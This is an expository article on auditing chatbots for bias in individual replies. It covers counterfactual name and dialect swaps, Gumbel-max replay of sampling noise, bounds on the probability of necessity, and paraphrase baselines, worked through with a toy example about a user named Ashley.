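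Rewriting text with a language model handles context better. In *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing*, Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues (2022) used an early version of this method to test whether toxicity classifiers, programs that flag abusive comments, raised false alarms when a comment mentioned a minority. They gave a language model a few example rewrites, an internet comment, and an instruction such as "make this not about Muslims", and the model returned up to 16 versions.

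The researchers checked the results in two stages. Software first discarded versions that were too far from the original in wording or meaning, along with those in which a classifier still detected a reference to the group. Human raters then judged four things:

- whether the text was fluent and consistent
- whether it still referred to the group, explicitly or implicitly
- whether it deserved the same label, toxic or non-toxic
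- how close it stayed to the original in meaning, on a scale from 0 to 4

A rewrite passed if it was fluent, contained no reference to the group, kept its label and scored at least 2 for meaning.

In one published example, a comment about Muslim women and headscarves, the model changed both the religion and the headscarves, which became yarmulkes. A simple word list would probably have missed the headscarves. But the model also changed the women to men. In another comment, it replaced "born transgender" with "born left-handed". That edit is sensible for testing whether the word "transgender" triggers a toxicity classifier, but it can't show what advice a transgender user would otherwise have received. An individual audit needs a stricter standard of similarity, and an edit that gives the user the other value of the attribute instead of just removing references to it.

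Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, use a similar method in a benchmark for medical triage, the decision about what care a patient needs. They first removed cases that contained words from a list of gender-specific terms. GPT-4o then rewrote the remaining cases, guided by hand-picked examples, to produce one version that reversed the patient's gender and another that removed signs of gender. Leaving out gender-specific cases makes the comparison cleaner, but means the results don't cover patients whose complaints involve their sex.

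The researchers also had doctors check whether the edits had changed the medical problem. They repeated their analysis on cases where most doctors gave the same recommendation before and after an edit. The five models still lost between 1.3 and 14.2 percentage points of accuracy on these cases, averaged over changes of gender and of tone. Gourabathina and colleagues acknowledge that an unchanged yes-or-no recommendation doesn't prove that two descriptions are medically equivalent. It's still a more relevant check than grammar, because it tests whether the edit altered anything that ought to affect the answer.

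For dialect, Tonneau and colleagues had a language model translate standard English into African American English, and a native speaker reviewed the output. Kondapally and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, using real tweets in the dialect and standard English versions written by crowd workers. An auditor handling a complaint from someone who writes in dialect would also have to translate into standard English, and should check that the new version isn't more formal or more detailed than the original.

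### Do different cues give the same result?

Eloundou and colleagues compared names stored in ChatGPT's memory with names in custom instructions, the profile that users can write for themselves. Across 66 tasks, the rates of harmful stereotypes under the two methods had a correlation of 0.97 (0.94 in another passage of the paper), where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. So the same tasks showed the most bias with both methods, though not at the same rates. Both methods supplied a name, so the result doesn't show that a name and a dialect, for example, would lead to the same conclusion.

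Tonneau and colleagues tested that directly. For each prompt $i$ and cue $c$, they measured how far the cue moved the average answer from the answer without any cue:

$$\Delta_i^{c} = \bar{y}_i^{\,c} - \bar{y}_i^{\,\text{no cue}}$$

They then correlated these shifts across prompts. The correlation was about 0.99 between different lists of Black names, about 0.84 between names and explicit statements, and only about 0.49 between dialect and the other cues.

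The 0.99 correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the shifts caused by Black names and by white names also correlated at about 0.99. Most of the agreement seems to come from adding a name to the prompt, whatever race it suggests. Weeber and colleagues report correlations of 0.91 to 0.96 between their six cues, but they correlated the answers themselves rather than the shifts. A model will recommend a higher salary for a surgeon than for a cashier under any cue, so answers to the same questions correlate strongly even if the cues have different effects.

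The choice of cue can reverse a finding. Tonneau and colleagues examined nine combinations of model and subject. In eight of them, at least one cue favoured Black users while another favoured white users, and the confidence intervals didn't overlap. Gender cues also conflicted in this way in eight combinations. An audit using a single cue would have disagreed with most cues about the direction of the difference in 32 per cent of cases for race and 23 per cent for gender. The majority isn't necessarily right, and some of the differences were small, but these figures make it hard to defend a general claim about race based on names alone.

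Tonneau and colleagues recommend testing several realistic cues and reporting each result separately. An individual audit should first test the cues that were in the user's prompt. If the chatbot had Ashley's name in memory and nothing else about her gender, changing the name there is the relevant test, even if an explicit statement would have had a larger effect. If her messages contained other cues, those could still have affected the response even when swapping the name makes no difference.

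### Why a long conversation can't simply be replayed

A long conversation is harder to change than a single prompt because the user's later messages depend on the chatbot's earlier replies. Suppose Ashley's conversation lasted ten turns, and after the cautious first reply she wrote that she didn't want to seem pushy. If the chatbot had told her to lead a visible project, she might have asked which one to choose. Her recorded second message may make no sense after the new reply, and nobody knows what she would have written instead. OpenAI's name study avoided this problem by replaying only first messages.

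An auditor can also keep the whole transcript, change the name throughout, and regenerate only the last reply. This shows whether the name affected that reply when the earlier conversation is held fixed. It can underestimate the total effect, because if the original name had already made the first nine replies more timid, the transcript with Anthony's name would contain those same replies.

The alternative is to have another language model play the user and respond to whatever the chatbot writes. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, compared such simulated users with real people. Participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria asked a customer-service chatbot to carry out retail tasks such as returning an order. The researchers sorted the tasks into six levels of difficulty and measured how far success rates with simulated and real users differed:

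$$\text{error} = \sum_i w_i \,\bigl|\, s_i^{\text{real}} - s_i^{\text{simulated}} \,\bigr|$$

Here $s_i$ is the success rate at difficulty level $i$, and $w_i$ is that level's share of the tasks that people completed. The error was 11.7 percentage points for American speakers of standard English and 20.3 for speakers of African American English. The chatbot also completed a smaller share of tasks for speakers of African American English (39.4 per cent) than for speakers of standard English (50.6 per cent). Simulated users were more polite than real ones and asked more questions.

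Seshadri and colleagues compared every group with the same generic simulated user and found that it resembled some people more than others. In a swap test, that mismatch could create a difference between groups or hide a real one. Their results don't show how well a simulator instructed to write in dialect would do. Changing only the model playing the user, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.5, raised the chatbot's success rate on the full set of retail tasks from 67.0 to 75.9 per cent.

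Simulated users also tend to be too cooperative. Real users get confused or annoyed and leave, while a model trained as an assistant usually keeps going until the task is finished. Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, tried to correct this by adjusting a model's internal activity in the direction associated with being a user. With the strongest adjustment, the model predicted that the user would give up early in 67 per cent of conversations, up from 48 per cent, but it was no better at predicting when they would leave. In simulated maths tutoring, the adjustment exaggerated the behaviour described in users' profiles and could override differences between individuals, which is a serious drawback in an audit of one person's case.

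A simulator's model of the user can also include the effects of the original chatbot's behaviour. *Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) examines the common practice of labelling users from finished conversations and training a simulator on those labels. In its example, a shopping assistant recommends two products equally often. Customers buy the first 80 per cent of the time and the second 20 per cent, so half of all conversations end in a purchase. A new assistant that recommends only the first product should sell to 80 per cent of customers. A simulator that assigns the labels "buyer" and "non-buyer" at the old rate still predicts 50 per cent, because the old recommendations affected who was labelled a buyer.

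The same mistake could easily occur in Ashley's case. If an auditor reads her whole conversation and tells the simulator that she is hesitant, the simulated Ashley will stay hesitant even when the chatbot encourages her. Yet the chatbot's timid replies may have caused the real Ashley's hesitation. Tennenholtz and colleagues recommend describing the user only by traits fixed before the conversation, or updating the description at each turn from what has happened so far. The auditor could then safely include Ashley's job and years of experience. The auditor still could not check the simulated messages against Ashley's own, because there is no record of how she responds to bolder advice.

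## Can an audit reconstruct the reply this user would have received?

Suppose Ashley complains about the first reply in a chat, and the name in the chatbot's memory is the only cue to her gender. A rerun under the name Anthony uses new random draws, so it can't show what she would have received under that name on that occasion. To test that particular response, the auditor has to reuse the original draws or infer what they could have been.

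Chatzi and colleagues compared new random draws with reused ones on a short story. Llama 3 8B-Instruct, a small open model, wrote about Captain Lyra, who finds a legendary island and loses its treasure as soon as she touches it. The researchers changed "Lyra" to "Maeve" in the first sentence and had the model write the rest again. With new draws, the story departed from the original after a few words. With the original draws, the second sentence was identical and the captain again found the island, but this time she wished for her lost love, who came back. The name therefore affected the plot, but gender is unlikely to be the reason, since both captains are women.

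### Replaying the same random draws

Both Chatzi and colleagues and Ravfogel and colleagues use the Gumbel-max method. It gives every token in the vocabulary a random number of its own, adds that number to the logarithm of the token's probability, and picks the token with the highest total:

$$t = \arg\max_i \left(\log p_i + U_i\right)$$

The numbers $U_i$ are independent draws from the standard Gumbel distribution, in which the probability of a value no greater than $x$ is $\exp(-\exp(-x))$. With this noise, the method selects each token with probability exactly $p_i$, so a chatbot can use it without changing any user's chance of receiving a given reply.

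To find the counterfactual reply, the auditor changes the name and has the model compute new probabilities $q_i$ for the first token. The auditor then adds the stored noise for that position to the logarithms of the new probabilities and takes the token with the highest total. The auditor appends this token to the text and repeats the calculation for each later position, using the noise stored for that position, until the reply ends.

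As a toy example, suppose the chatbot chooses one of three complete replies in a single draw: wait for your annual review, consider extra duties, or lead a visible project. Their probabilities are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 for Ashley and 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 for Anthony. The natural logarithm of 0.4 is −0.92 and that of 0.3 is −1.20.

| Reply | Noise | Total for Ashley | Total for Anthony |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.10 | −0.82 | −1.10 |
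| Consider | 0.90 | **−0.30** | −0.30 |
| Lead | 0.80 | −0.40 | **−0.12** |

With this noise, Ashley gets advice to consider extra duties and Anthony gets advice to lead a project, so the name changed the advice in this case. If the noise for the third reply had been 0.50, its total for Anthony would have been −0.42, and both users would have got the same advice.

The operator doesn't have to store all this noise, which would come to 50 million numbers for a reply of 500 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000. Chatzi and colleagues instead save the internal state of the random number generator before each token, a short list of integers from which the software can regenerate the noise later. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) likewise replays recorded noise on a changed input to produce counterfactual versions of students' writing.

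Using the same random seed for both runs isn't enough. A seed is the number from which the generator computes its whole sequence of draws. Chatzi and colleagues point out that the draws no longer line up with the same token positions when the two inputs differ in length. If the model resumes the captain's story at the twentieth token, the generator starts again at its first draw, so the twentieth token gets the noise originally used for the first. An auditor can avoid this by regenerating Ashley's whole reply from its first token. But the seed fixes only the draws, not the rule that turns them into tokens, and different rules can give different replies from the same draws.

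Researchers chose the Gumbel-max rule mainly for a property called counterfactual stability. If the model actually picked token $t$, another token $t'$ can replace it in the replay only if

$$\frac{q_{t'}}{p_{t'}} > \frac{q_t}{p_t}$$

The replay can switch from token $t$ to another token only if the change of name raised the other token's probability by a larger factor than $t$'s (or lowered it by a smaller one). Token $t$ was chosen because it had the highest total, and changing the name adds $\log(q_i/p_i)$ to the total of each token $i$. A token that gains no more than $t$ therefore stays below it. Chatzi and colleagues give the example of a model that picks A over B when their probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. If a change to the input raises A's probability to 0.7, the replay gives A every time, while a rerun would give B 30 per cent of the time.

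Chatzi and colleagues also tested the method on replies to 2,000 real chatbot questions. They replaced one token in each reply, regenerated the rest with either the original random draws or new ones, and counted the edits needed to turn the new text back into the original. For both models, reusing the original draws kept the text closer to the original reply. Many chatbots discard unlikely tokens before sampling, which removes the guarantee of stability, but reusing the draws still kept the text closer when the tests included this step.

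Replay probably becomes less informative towards the end of a long reply, because the stored noise is tied to word positions. If the new reply has one extra word near the beginning, the model chooses each later word using the noise originally used for the word after it. From that point on, the text may resemble an ordinary rerun.

### A test on fictional people

Chatzi and colleagues used replay to look for bias in census records invented by two small open models, Llama 3 8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct. They kept 114 records from the first and 158 from the second. Each record gave a person's age, sex, citizenship, race, ethnicity, marital status, number of children, occupation, income and education, in that order. A model writes from left to right, so each entry can influence only the entries after it.

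The researchers changed a person's sex and replayed the rest of the record in two ways. To measure the total effect on income, they let every later entry change, including occupation. To measure the direct effect, they kept all the other entries before income unchanged and regenerated the record from income onwards.

In Llama's records, most men would have had the same or a lower income if they had been women, and most women would have had the same or a higher income if they had been men. Yet the median incomes of the invented men and women were identical, so comparing medians would not have revealed this pattern. The total effect varied more from person to person than the direct effect.

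In Ministral's records, Native Americans and Pacific Islanders would have had more education if they had been of any other race, and Asian Americans would have had less. Changing Asian Americans' race to Black shifted their occupations from science and engineering towards the humanities.

Because the researchers ran the sampler themselves and knew every draw, they could say what the software would have written for each person. But these people are fictional, and their sex is a word in the model's own output, so the experiment doesn't show how either model treats a user. Replay also wasn't needed to find the average effect, since new draws would give the same mean change in income with enough records. Reusing the draws mainly makes that change easier to see in a small sample, and also gives a result for each individual.

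### Inferring the draws from the text

In most complaints nobody will have stored the draws. Ravfogel and colleagues work backwards from the text to noise that could have produced it. For each token in the original reply, their algorithm takes three steps:

1. Draw a winning total from the standard Gumbel distribution and assign it to the token that the model actually picked.
2. Draw a total for every other token from a Gumbel distribution centred on the logarithm of that token's probability, accepting only values below the winning total.
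3. Subtract the logarithm of each token's probability from its total. What remains is the noise.

The auditor then reuses this noise with the changed prompt, drawing more if the new reply runs longer than the old one. Since many sets of noise fit the same text, the auditor repeats the whole procedure and counts how often the reply changes. This gives a probability that the reply changes, rather than the yes or no the auditor would get if the original draws had been stored.

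An unlikely token usually needs high noise to be chosen. In step 3, a chosen token with a probability of 1 per cent gets noise 4.6 points higher than its winning total, because the natural logarithm of 0.01 is −4.6. The replay reuses that noise at the same position in the new reply. An unusual phrase in the reply to Ashley would therefore tend to reappear in the reply to Anthony, as long as the model still gave it a similar probability.

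Ravfogel and colleagues mostly changed the model rather than the prompt. In one experiment they edited GPT2-XL, an old open model, so that it would place the Louvre in Rome. They took 75 sentences in which the original model had mentioned both Paris and the Louvre, inferred the noise, and replayed it through the edited model. Rome replaced Paris in 54.6 per cent of the new sentences. The other 45.4 per cent still had Paris, and this experiment can't show whether that was because the edit hadn't fully worked or because the replay favours the original token.

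The edits also changed unrelated text. When the researchers replayed sentences that began with the first words of random Wikipedia sentences, the Louvre edit and a similar one about koalas each altered 10 to 15 per cent of the text.

The algorithm requires the model's scores for the whole vocabulary at every position, so it works for open models but not for a chatbot whose operator reveals only the text. It also assumes that the original reply came from a Gumbel-max sampler, or from one that would have behaved the same way if the user had had the other name.

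### How the answer depends on the coupling

The last assumption is a coupling, and it can change the result a great deal. In the toy example, Ashley received the second reply, the advice to consider extra duties, which has a probability of 0.3 under either name. An auditor can calculate the chance that she would have received a different reply as Anthony under each of several couplings.

The **Gumbel-max** method picks the reply with the highest value of $\log p_i + U_i$, where each $U_i$ has a standard Gumbel distribution. This is also the reply with the lowest value of $E_i/p_i$, where $E_i = \exp(-U_i)$ has an exponential distribution with mean 1. If $E_i/p_i$ is treated as a finishing time in a race, the "consider" reply wins under both names if it finishes before each rival under both sets of probabilities.

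To lose to "consider" under Ashley's name, "wait" needs $E_1/0.4 > E_2/0.3$, or $E_1 > \tfrac{4}{3}E_2$. Under Anthony's name it needs only $E_1 > E_2$, so the first condition is the stricter one. For "lead" it is the other way round, and the stricter condition is $E_3 > \tfrac{4}{3}E_2$. An exponential variable with mean 1 exceeds a value $x$ with probability $e^{-x}$, so the probability that "consider" wins under both names is

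$$\int_0^\infty e^{-t}\, e^{-\frac{4}{3}t}\, e^{-\frac{4}{3}t}\, dt = \frac{1}{1+\frac{4}{3}+\frac{4}{3}} = \frac{3}{11}$$

Ashley had a 0.3 chance of getting "consider". Given that she got it, the chance of getting it again as Anthony is $\tfrac{3}{11}/0.3 = \tfrac{10}{11}$, or 91 per cent. The chance of a different reply is 9 per cent, and by stability that reply could only have been the advice to lead a project.

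**Inverse-transform sampling**, the ordinary method, lays the probabilities end to end on a line. In the order wait, consider, lead, the segment for "consider" runs from 0.4 to 0.7 for Ashley and from 0.3 to 0.6 for Anthony. Ashley received "consider", so her random number was between 0.4 and 0.7. With the same number, Anthony gets "consider" if it was below 0.6 and "lead" if it was above. The chance of a different reply is therefore $0.1/0.3$, or 33 per cent.

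This figure depends on the order of the replies. If "consider" came first, its segment would run from 0 to 0.3 under either name, and the chance of a different reply would be zero. The chance would also be zero if "consider" came last. In a real model, the order is set by the order of tokens in the vocabulary, which is unrelated to how the model treats men and women.

If Anthony's run uses fresh, independent noise, he gets "consider" with probability 0.3, whatever reply Ashley received.

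| Coupling | Chance of a different reply |
|---|---|
| Gumbel-max | 9% |
| Inverse transform, "consider" in the middle | 33% |
| Inverse transform, "consider" at either end | 0% |
| Fresh independent draw | 70% |
| Any coupling that fits the probabilities | 0–100% |

The last row follows from two extreme cases. In the first, all the draws that gave Ashley "consider" would also give it to Anthony, which is possible because both have a 0.3 chance of it. In the second, all of those draws would give Anthony "wait", which also has a probability of 0.3 for him. The draws that gave Ashley "wait", with a total probability of 0.4, would then be split between "consider" (0.3) and "lead" (0.1) for him, and the draws that gave her "lead" would still give him "lead". His probabilities would still be 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, but Ashley's reply of "consider" would certainly have been different. *Identifying and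 bounding the probability of necessity for causes of effects* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2024) derives general limits for outcomes with more than two values, which also give 0 to 100 per cent here.

Requiring stability narrows the range of possible answers but still leaves more than one. Only "lead" became more likely under Anthony's name, by 10 percentage points. Under stability, those points could come from draws that gave Ashley "wait", from draws that gave her "consider", or from both. Her reply stays the same if they all come from "wait" and changes with probability $0.1/0.3$ if they all come from "consider", so any probability of change from 0 to 33 per cent is compatible with stability. In *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Beckers (2025) cites proofs that, in general, many causal models satisfy stability and still give very different counterfactuals.

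Ravfogel and colleagues defend Gumbel-max partly by citing precedent. Economists and psychologists have long modelled choice by adding independent noise to each option's score and picking the highest total. If a sampler does this with more than two tokens and the same noise distribution for each, only Gumbel noise gives the right probabilities. But this argument applies only to samplers that add noise to scores, which inverse-transform sampling doesn't do.

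### What the probabilities alone can establish

The range is often narrower when the auditor asks about a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether the advice was cautious. The probability of necessity is the probability that the advice Ashley received would not have been cautious under Anthony's name, given that it was cautious under hers.

Let $p$ be the probability of cautious advice under Ashley's name and $q$ the probability under Anthony's. Let $b$ be the probability of draws that produce cautious advice under both names. Then

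$$PN = \frac{p-b}{p} = 1 - \frac{b}{p}$$

Repeated runs give the auditor $p$ and $q$, but not $b$. Still, $b$ can't be larger than $p$ or $q$. It also can't be smaller than $p+q-1$, because two sets of draws with a combined probability above 1 must overlap. Putting these limits into the formula gives

$$\max\left(0,\; 1-\frac{q}{p}\right) \;\le\; PN \;\le\; \min\left(1,\; \frac{1-q}{p}\right)$$

Tian and Pearl (2013) proved in *Probabilities of Causation* that bounds of this kind are the tightest available without further assumptions. The table shows these bounds for four pairs of probabilities. The second pair gives the rates of cautious advice from the earlier example, in which Ashley got bold advice 45 per cent of the time and Anthony 60 per cent.

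| Cautious advice, Ashley ($p$) | Cautious advice, Anthony ($q$) | Lowest $PN$ | Highest $PN$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 1 |
| 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 1 |
| 0.52 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.44 |

In the first row, the lower bound is $1 - 0.25/0.30 = 0.17$. The upper formula gives $0.75/0.30 = 2.5$, so the upper bound is 1. The probability that the name made a difference could therefore be anywhere from 0.17 to 1. In the third row, the lower bound is $1 - 0.05/0.52 = 0.90$. The gap between 0.05 and 0.52 is about as large as the one in OpenAI's "ece" prompt, so for some requests an auditor could reach a firm conclusion about a single reply without knowing anything about the sampler.

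The lower bound exceeds one half when $p$ is more than twice $q$. This threshold matters because some courts ask whether a cause was more likely than not responsible for an injury. Whether two rates meet it depends on their ratio, not their difference, so 2 and 0.9 per cent pass while 90 and 60 per cent fail. With rates of 90 and 60 per cent, the upper bound is also below one half, so the auditor can conclude that the name probably did not make the difference, even though it raised the chance of cautious advice by 30 percentage points. A lower bound of one half or less doesn't normally support that conclusion on its own, as the first row shows.

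These probabilities should come from Ashley's own prompt, since an average over many users can hide individual effects. Zhang, Wang and Miao (2025), in *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution*, give an example with two groups of equal size. In one group, a treatment raises the rate of an outcome from 10 to 40 per cent. In the other, it lowers the rate from 80 to 10 per cent. Over both groups, the rate falls from 45 to 25 per cent, so the treatment appears to prevent the outcome, and the lower bound on the probability of necessity is zero. But four-fifths of the treated people with the outcome belong to the first group, where the lower bound is $1 - 0.10/0.40 = 0.75$. The bound in the second group is zero, so the average over all the treated people with the outcome is 0.6.

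The auditor also has to allow for error in the estimates. With 1,000 replies under each name, observed rates of 30 and 25 per cent would give a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.04 to 0.28 for the lower bound. Rates of 52 and 5 per cent would give an interval of about 0.87 to 0.93.

The same formula is less useful when the outcome is the exact text of the reply, because it counts every change of wording, and Ashley is unlikely to care about most of them. Suppose the probability of each of the 200 tokens in Ashley's reply would have been multiplied by 0.99 under Anthony's name. The whole text would then have been $0.99^{200}$, or 13 per cent, as likely, so the chance that at least one word would have changed is at least 87 per cent.

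### Does Gumbel-max favour finding no difference?

When a single draw decides between two outcomes, Gumbel-max always gives the lower bound. By stability, a name that makes cautious advice less likely can turn cautious advice into bold advice but never the reverse. Every draw that gives Anthony cautious advice therefore also gives it to Ashley, so $b = q$ and $PN = 1 - q/p$. With rates of 30 and 25 per cent, the chance that the name mattered is 17 per cent under Gumbel-max, although any value from there up to 100 per cent is consistent with the evidence.

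A company under investigation would prefer the Gumbel-max coupling. This coupling also makes a positive finding more convincing, because if it gives a probability above one half in such a case, every other coupling does too. A negative finding is much weaker evidence.

*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) criticizes token-level replay for raising the probability of the original token even when its meaning has changed. In the paper's example, a model playing a text adventure picks option 2, which is to hide from a bear. In the counterfactual scene, the animal is a lion and option 2 is to face it. Replay makes option 2 more likely because the model picked "2" before, although a cautious player should now choose another option.

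Their alternative carries over the meaning of the original reply. The researchers first classify the reply by an abstract feature, such as caution. They infer the noise behind that feature from its observed value, then use the noise to work out how likely each value would be in the new situation. Finally, they choose a reply with the resulting value, giving more weight to replies that are more probable under the model. The method needs only samples from the model, so it also works on a chatbot whose internal scores are secret.

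Pona and colleagues tested this on short biographies by GPT2-XL, after adjusting the model's internal activity to make biographies of men more like biographies of women. The most likely profession changed in 4 per cent of cases with their method, compared with 40 per cent with token-level replay. They also tested the same model on Reddit comments, this time changing a word in the prompt. The most likely emotion changed in 2 per cent of cases with their method, compared with 32 per cent with token-level replay.

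That consistency is useful for editing a biography without changing the person's job, but in a bias audit it could hide the effect under investigation. If a surgeon becomes a nurse when the biography is rewritten to describe a woman, the auditor wants to detect that change, and a method that carries the profession over will tend to remove it. If the auditor carries over the cautious tone of Ashley's reply, the method will be more likely to produce a cautious reply to Anthony. The auditor could instead carry over another feature, such as the topic, and then compare the tone. But choosing a feature to carry over assumes that it would have stayed the same, and that assumption can affect the result as much as the choice of sampler.

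Beckers, by contrast, defends the fresh draw. On this view, a language model's choices are meant to be truly random, and the way the software imitates randomness isn't part of the model. In Pearl's guessing game, the coin would still have landed heads if the player had guessed tails, because the toss doesn't depend on the guess. But a token does depend on the prompt, so Ashley's reply gives no information about what the model would have picked from a different prompt, and the right counterfactual probabilities are those of a rerun. The response-level question is then as easy to answer as the prompt-level one, because both have the same answer.

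A fresh draw has its own bias, towards finding a difference. Beckers gives an example in which a system picks one of 1,000 outputs with equal probability, whatever the input. When the input changes, any stable coupling gives the same output, while a fresh draw gives a different one 99.9 per cent of the time. If the input were a user's name, that figure would correctly describe how often a rerun gives a different output, but it would be a very misleading measure of whether the name mattered.

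Beckers lets auditors add stability by excluding the replies it rules out and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. In the toy example this leaves "consider" at 0.3 and "lead" at 0.4, so the chance of a different reply is $0.4/0.7$, or 57 per cent. The calculation requires no knowledge of the sampler. But when its results are averaged over Ashley's possible replies, they don't match the model's probabilities for Anthony. He could get "wait" only when Ashley also got it, which gives him a $0.4 \times 0.3 = 12$ per cent chance of that reply, while the model gives him a 30 per cent chance. Gumbel-max and inverse-transform sampling both reproduce the 30 per cent.

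### When the coupling is part of the software

Much of this dispute disappears if the chatbot uses Gumbel-max and its operator has saved the generator's states. The code and the stored noise then determine which reply the chatbot would have produced under the other name, so the auditor doesn't need to assume a coupling. The result is a yes or no, except when hardware rounding could decide a near tie either way. The same is true of inverse-transform sampling if the auditor has the random numbers and the order of the tokens. If the original reply came from a different sampler, a Gumbel-max replay doesn't settle the question, because it shows what another program would have done.

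Beckers accepts that how a sampler actually works can settle the question but doubts that anyone should care about the answer. If the software computes its seed from the time of day, the reply Anthony would have received on Tuesday could differ from the one he would have received on Wednesday, even though the model, the prompt and the probabilities are the same. An answer that changes with such details applies only to that run.

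Ashley could reply that her complaint is about that particular run. Someone whose ticket was removed from a prize draw has a real grievance, even if the ticket might have lost on another day. But two chatbots could give every user identical odds and still differ on whether her name changed her reply. One might use Gumbel-max, and the other might compute its seed from the full prompt, including the stored name. Changing the name would then change all of the second chatbot's draws, so the 70 per cent figure for a fresh draw would be how often its replies actually change. An operator could reduce that figure by replacing the sampler, without making the chatbot's likely advice any fairer.

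## How can an auditor tell an effect of the attribute from a model's general instability?

Suppose an auditor runs Ashley's question thousands of times under each name and finds that the chatbot gives cautious advice 55 per cent of the time under her name and 40 per cent under Anthony's. Sampling noise doesn't explain a difference that large, but gender may not be the reason either. Language models often answer differently after any change to a prompt, even one that preserves the meaning. Replaying the original random draws removes the sampling noise but not this sensitivity to wording.

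Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, tested a small version of DeepSeek-R1 on 919 medical exam questions, each describing a patient whose gender was not medically relevant. Swapping the gendered words changed the model's answer in 14.9 per cent of cases. When the researchers kept the gender the same and had another model reword one sentence of each question, 14.1 per cent of the answers changed. A difference that small could easily be chance. Without the second test, the first result would have looked like evidence of a serious problem with gender.

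A larger version of the model was more stable. The gender swap changed 7.4 per cent of its answers and the rewording changed 6.0 per cent, a statistically significant difference. So gender seemed to have some effect on the larger model, but one much smaller than 7.4 per cent.

### Why every edit changes more than one thing

Yang and colleagues explain the problem with a principle from causal inference, that the effect of a treatment is well defined only if every way of carrying it out has the same result. An auditor can change a patient's gender in many ways, such as replacing "woman" with "man" or "female" with "male", or changing only the pronouns. Each of these also changes how common the words are and how they fit into the sentence. The edit is therefore a compound treatment, which combines the intended change with incidental ones, and the auditor can't tell from the new answer which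 of them mattered.

An auditor could repeat the test with many wordings and check that the results agree. Yang and colleagues instead estimate how much rewording alone changes a model's response. They use a paraphrase as a baseline edit, much like a placebo in a drug trial.

For a fair comparison, a paraphrase should change about as much of the text as the attribute edit does, because models can change more answers when more of the text is reworded. When researchers reworded 5 per cent of the tokens in a set of medical cases, a small Llama model changed 6 per cent of its answers about whether the patient could manage at home. When they reworded 60 per cent, it changed 14 per cent. They had GPT-5.2 rewrite each text until the share of changed tokens was within half a percentage point of the share changed by the gender edit. If 50 attempts failed, they used the closest version that changed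 fewer tokens than the gender edit. In one 58-token case, the gender edit and the paraphrase each changed one token, with the paraphrase replacing "somewhat" with "fairly" in the description of an intense ache.

Any paraphrase may change a prompt's meaning, especially in medicine, where a small change of emphasis can suggest a different diagnosis. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that such changes make the baseline too large and a real effect of gender harder to detect. A company could therefore help its chatbot pass the audit by rewording the prompts more heavily. If the only cue is a name in the chatbot's memory, as in Ashley's case, a better baseline edit is probably to substitute another woman's name that suggests a similar age and background.

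### Measuring the size and direction of a change

The flip rate counts only changes of answer. If an edit lowers the probability of "yes" from 95 to 85 per cent, the most likely answer is still "yes" and the flip rate may miss the change. Yang and colleagues therefore also use the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares the probabilities directly. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ with average $M = \tfrac12(P+Q)$, it is

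$$JSD(P,Q) = \tfrac12\sum_k P(k)\log_2\frac{P(k)}{M(k)} + \tfrac12\sum_k Q(k)\log_2\frac{Q(k)}{M(k)}$$

The result is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never give the same answer. For the change from 95 to 85 per cent, it is about 0.02.

For each prompt, the researchers subtract the divergence caused by the paraphrase from the divergence caused by the gender edit, then use a paired t-test to check whether the average difference is above zero. For flip rates they use a bootstrap: they resample the prompts 1,000 times, with repeats allowed, and count how often the gender edit produces no more flips than the paraphrase. In simulations, the divergence test detected moderate effects that the flip-rate test nearly always missed. But computing divergence requires the model's token probabilities, which many commercial chatbots don't provide, and next-token probabilities are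 weak evidence about a whole page of advice.

Neither measure shows who benefits. For that, Yang and colleagues use a signed regression:

$$\Delta_i = \beta d_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $\Delta_i$ is the model's score after the gender edit minus its score after the baseline edit, $d_i$ is +1 if the edit made the person a woman and −1 if it made the person a man, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the remaining variation. Changes in random directions cancel out, so $\beta$ is far from zero only if the model tends to favour one gender.

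### What happened to earlier findings of bias

Yang and colleagues applied these methods to MedPerturb, an earlier benchmark from Gourabathina and colleagues. The original analysis had found that models reacted more than doctors did to a patient's gender and tone. The new analysis covered 100 cases, three yes-or-no questions about care, two Llama models and four kinds of edit. Two of the edits swapped or removed the patient's gender, and the other two made the description more hesitant or more colourful. Five measures for each combination gave 120 tests. After correction for the number of tests, only five showed a larger effect than the paraphrase. None of these involved the gender edits, and all five involved colourful language and the smaller model.

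When each edit was compared only with reruns of the unchanged prompt, 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model showed an effect larger than sampling noise, including a gender swap on two questions for the larger model. Only two of those 14 also exceeded the effect of the paraphrase. Yang and colleagues point out that differences between the two tests may explain some of this drop. The sample of 100 cases is also too small to rule out small effects.

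They also repeated Q-Pain, a test of whether models deny pain relief more often to some groups, using an old model, GPT-2 Large. Five of 28 comparisons between groups defined by race and gender showed significant differences. In four of the five, a paraphrase of the same length also had a significant effect. That alone doesn't invalidate the finding about race, because two significant effects can differ in size or direction. The signed regression, a more direct check, showed no significant disadvantage for Asian men compared with white men beyond the effect of the paraphrase.

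A third re-analysis is less convincing. Yang and colleagues ran two Llama models on DiscrimEval, a set of decision scenarios in which Tamkin and colleagues had found that a different model favoured women. They compared a 60-year-old white man with 14 other descriptions of the person, and none had a significantly larger effect than a paraphrase. Yet describing the person as Black multiplied the odds of a favourable answer from the larger model by about 2.7 on average. The tests compared only the sizes of the changes, and paraphrases could produce changes just as large by raising the odds in some scenarios and lowering them in others. The result therefore doesn't rule out a consistent preference.

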